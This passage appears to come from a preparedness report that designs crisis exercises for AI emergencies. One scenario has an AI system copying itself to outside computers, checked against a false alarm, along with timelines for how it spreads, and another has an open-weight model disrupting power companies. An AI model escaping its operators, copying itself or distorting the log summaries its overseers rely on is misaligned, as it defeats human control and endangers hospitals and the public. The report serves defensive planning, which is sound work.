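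Organizers should write those answers beforehand and test them. NASA's planners held a dry run before the 2024 asteroid exercise. An AI exercise needs a dry run in which somebody asks awkward questions to try to solve the mystery earlier than the organizers intend.

### A running clock

In Locked Shields, attacks continue while teams are still discussing the previous ones. Millennium Challenge had a running clock only during the day because there weren't enough staff to run the exercise overnight. Van Riper's forces could not begin significant attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. The controllers revised the night rules twice in two days, and one version let US ground forces, but not their opponents, start combat.

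An escaped AI system would keep running overnight, but a 24-hour exercise is expensive. A cheaper option is to start at an awkward time, such as 5 p.m. on the Friday before a holiday, and let players call only people who are actually on duty. Such an exercise might have revealed that the radar operators needed for asteroid 2024 YR4 were away.

In the 2025 GridEx exercise, more than 370 organizations practiced their emergency plans simultaneously for two days, and a tabletop exercise followed on the third (American Public Power Association, 2025). AI companies and agencies could run both parts on a smaller scale, so that leaders discuss delays their own staff have just experienced.

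### Exercise 1: a suspected loss of control

This exercise uses Larkfield AI, the fictional company from the sample holding statement. Two groups play it in separate rooms on the same day. In one group's scenario, an AI system has copied itself to outside computers, and in the other's, a faulty backup program has caused a false alarm. The organizers assign the scenarios by lottery and tell neither group which it has.

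Each room needs an engineer, a security manager, a lawyer and an executive who can order a shutdown, all from real AI companies and playing their own roles. It also needs an outside evaluator, a CISA official, a cloud provider representative and a manager from a hospital that uses the affected data center.

| Clock | Injects | Decision | What note-takers record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 First alert | A monitor detects unauthorized outside connections by an AI agent. An engineer blames a software update. | Whom to call and which records to save | The time of each call and whether anyone answered |
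| 10:30 Conflicting reports | The cloud provider finds activity it can't explain. A second monitor finds nothing. | Whether to notify the government | Each player's written estimate that the escape is real, with reasons |
| 11:00 Suspect tool | Players learn that an assistant built on the suspect model wrote their log summaries. | What to recheck, and how | Which decisions relied on the summaries |
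| 11:30 Choice | Independent logs are due at 2:00. The hospital asks whether to cancel the afternoon's operations. | Isolate the data center, block its outside connections or wait | Who gave the order, on what authority, and how long it took to reach someone who could carry it out |
| 2:00 Logs | The logs confirm an escape in one room and a faulty backup program in the other. | What to tell the public, and when to lift any restrictions | What evidence players wanted before giving the all-clear |

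Facilitators keep the clock running at 11:30 even if players haven't answered. In the room with the real escape, the exercise staff keep a hidden count of the outside organizations whose computers the system has reached. The count is four at 11:00 and doubles every half hour until players isolate the data center. This assumes the system still needs the data center to spread. Gruetzemacher describes a similar short period, in which an escaped system still depends on computers that people can identify.

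Blocking outside connections is a less drastic step that slows the doubling to once an hour. The table shows the results by 2:00 of each choice at noon, assuming that players who haven't yet isolated the data center do so when the logs arrive. It also assumes that eight people warn the affected organizations and that each call takes 15 minutes.

| Choice at noon | If the escape is real | If it is a false alarm |
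|---|---|---|
| Isolate | 16 organizations to warn, taking half an hour | The hospital cancels an afternoon of operations |
| Block outside connections | 64 organizations, taking two hours | Some customers lose service for two hours |
| Wait | 256 organizations, taking eight hours | Nobody loses service |

Players see none of these numbers at noon, so the organizers should judge the decision by what players knew at the time. A group that waits during a false alarm may have reasoned badly and been lucky. If players are still arguing at 12:30, they have in effect chosen to wait.

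The two rooms must receive the same evidence until 2:00. If the opponent team sends a false message in an engineer's name in one room, the false-alarm room must receive an equally strange message with an innocent explanation, such as an employee who misread an instruction. The opponent team should also be visible in both rooms, since its absence from one would reveal that the incident there is a false alarm.

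Players will still expect trouble, because exercises usually involve a real incident. Half of the alarms in this exercise are real, probably far more than in ordinary work, so players might learn to isolate systems too readily. Facilitators could counter this by giving the monitor a history, such as 40 earlier alarms, all harmless. Players should also ask how reliably the monitor catches real cases.

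After 2:00, the players in the room with the real escape have to clean up without letting the system start again. One option is to restart the computers in a limited "safe mode", as Gruetzemacher suggests, until someone verifies that the threat is gone. The players in the false-alarm room have to call off the emergency and explain why it was reasonable to declare it, a task that asteroid exercises have skipped.

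### Exercise 2: an attack using a downloaded model

In the second exercise, attackers use an open-weight model to disrupt the power supply. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own computers. The attackers therefore don't need an account that the developer could suspend. Somani and colleagues also point out that people can modify such models with little oversight.

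Most of the decisions therefore fall to the victims and the government. Control-room supervisors and executives from several of the scenario's ten power companies should take part, along with a hospital manager, a state emergency manager, and officials from CISA, the FBI and the Defense Department. Representatives of the model's developer and the website that hosts it should also attend, mainly so that everyone learns how little the developer and the website can do.

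| Clock | Injects | Decision | What note-takers record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 a.m. Disruption | Operators at two companies no longer trust their screens. A hospital is on backup power. | Whether to run equipment by hand, and whom to warn | How long a warning takes to reach the other eight companies |
| 7:00 Responsibility | Criminals demand money. An intelligence report blames a foreign government. | Whether the police or the military should lead | Steps that players delay until they know who is responsible |
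| 8:00 Choice | Investigators need until 6:00 p.m. to find out which other companies are at risk. | Which of the eight should disconnect their control systems now | Who can order a private company to disconnect |
| 10:00 Model | A researcher identifies the model. Its developer can't disable downloaded copies. | What to ask of the developer and the website, and whether to name the model publicly | Requests that nobody can fulfill |
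| Noon onward Reply | The attackers change targets. The usual conference line fails. | Where to send spare crews | Which decisions the opponent team exploited |

Facilitators can run the afternoon faster than real time, as long as players know the rate. The injects describe the attack's effects but not its method, so that a leaked copy would not help a real attacker.

The choice at 8:00 a.m. depends on how long staff can run the equipment by hand. Suppose each company has enough trained people to do this for 12 hours. If all eight companies disconnect at 8:00 a.m., their crews can continue until 8:00 p.m., two hours after the investigators expect to finish. If only four disconnect, the opponent team can attack the other four.

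At 5:00 p.m., an inject delays the investigators' answer until 10:00 p.m. By 8:00 p.m., players must choose between reconnecting without knowing whether it is safe and keeping exhausted crews at work. If they had borrowed a third more staff that morning, the crews could have lasted until midnight. The opponent team can also delay its next attack until the crews tire.

The organizers should keep the damage below the level of an obvious act of war, because a clear military attack would settle who leads the response. In *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the organizers of another exercise want Washington to prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services without starting open conflict. The organizers of this exercise should also avoid adding more crises. Eligible Receiver included a hijacked ship and hostages,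 and similar additions here would leave players little time for the power companies.

Note-takers should mark every decision that would have been different if the attackers had not used AI. For example, the model might let a small group attack more companies at once, which would make spare crews scarcer. If they mark few decisions, the power industry could add an AI inject to GridEx instead of paying for a separate exercise.

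### Writing a scenario when experts disagree

The half-hour doubling in Exercise 1 is invented, and many experts would reject it. Somani and colleagues found no clear consensus even on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control. If the organizers negotiated a compromise among the experts, they might get a scenario that nobody believed.

They could instead run two versions of the exercise, each with rules set by one of two experts who disagree. An exercise designer would keep everything else the same. Suppose the second expert thinks the count would double only every six hours. In that expert's version, it would reach about six organizations by 2:00 instead of 256, and waiting for the logs would do very little harm.

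Some findings will be the same in both versions. For example, if neither group can reach the cloud provider, somebody should fix that whichever expert is right. When a finding depends on the version, the after-action report should state the condition, such as that isolating the data center before the logs arrive makes sense only if the system spreads quickly.

Before play begins, each expert should also list the moves they consider impossible. The organizers can label every inject as something that has already happened, something researchers have produced in tests, or something experts dispute. Several of the 2026 escapes would fit the first label. Players should see the labels only after the exercise, or they might take the disputed injects less seriously.

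The sponsor should not have the final choice of rules. Millennium Challenge was set in 2007, but the US team had weapons that the Pentagon did not expect to field until well after that year. Van Riper's side could use only what it was likely to have by then. An AI company could make a similar mistake by giving its own side a monitor that detects every escape. Testing an imaginary monitor is reasonable if other groups play without it, because the comparison may show whether the monitor would be worth building.

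Exercise 1 has four versions, which combine two causes with two rates of spread, so running each version with three groups would take 12 runs. A sponsor who can afford only two versions should probably vary the cause and keep the rate of spread fixed. False alarms are likely to be much more common than escapes, and officials have had less practice with them.

### Should AI systems play roles?

Twelve runs would need a lot of staff, and AI systems could do some of the work. They could play hundreds of worried customers and reporters at once, give both rooms consistent answers and keep going through the night. An AI opponent could also react faster than a human team, which might make the pace more realistic for players. CCDCOE uses AI in key parts of Locked Shields with help from industry and academic partners, though it doesn't specify whether the AI plays any roles.

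Using AI to play the escaped system is riskier. A model asked to act as a rogue AI might imitate science fiction, or its safety training might make it give up too easily. Either way, its behavior would be weak evidence of what a real escaped system would do, and players might find it more convincing than they should. The model would also see the responders' containment plans, and so might the company that runs it. Connecting an AI opponent to a real network would be reckless after the escapes of 2026.

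AI systems are best suited to playing the public and the press, with a person checking what they write. A human should lead the opponent team. If the team uses a model for ideas, it should run the model on a computer without internet access and approve every move. Some runs should have only human role-players, so the organizers can check whether players behave differently. The staff should be able to finish the exercise if the AI stops working, since they are asking players to do the same.

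### Practices to keep, change and add

| Practice | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No-fault discussion | Keep | People hide gaps if they fear blame. Company staff also need written rules on who may see the notes. |
| Officials speaking for their own agencies | Keep | They know whether a procedure exists, while an analyst playing them has to guess. |
| Note-taking forms matched to the injects | Keep | Analysts can trace a finding back to the discussion that produced it. |
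| Realistic notices marked "EXERCISE" | Keep | Players test the notice itself, and the label limits confusion if it leaks. |
| Checking progress on earlier gaps | Keep | Findings are easy to forget once the next crisis begins. |
| Scenarios written by the people who would assess the real threat | Change | A developer has a stake in how its product fails, so its engineers should check the facts and leave the plot to someone independent. |
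| One scenario for every group | Change | Rival versions reveal which findings depend on disputed claims about AI. |
| A single calculated probability | Change | Nobody can calculate one for an AI escape, so players need practice with conflicting estimates. |
| A stopped clock or jumps between dates | Change | A stopped clock suits questions of authority, but only a running one can test whether an order arrives in time. |
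| An opponent team | Add | Attackers and some AI systems would adapt to the response. |
| Tools that fail or give wrong answers | Add | The emergency may affect the computers that responders rely on. |
| A false-alarm version | Add | Players who always face a real emergency may learn to overreact, and they never practice an all-clear. |
| A start outside office hours | Add | An emergency that unfolds in hours may be over before the usual staff return. |
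| Cloud providers and others who would carry out a shutdown | Add | Officials can't learn how long an order takes if nobody present would have to obey it. |
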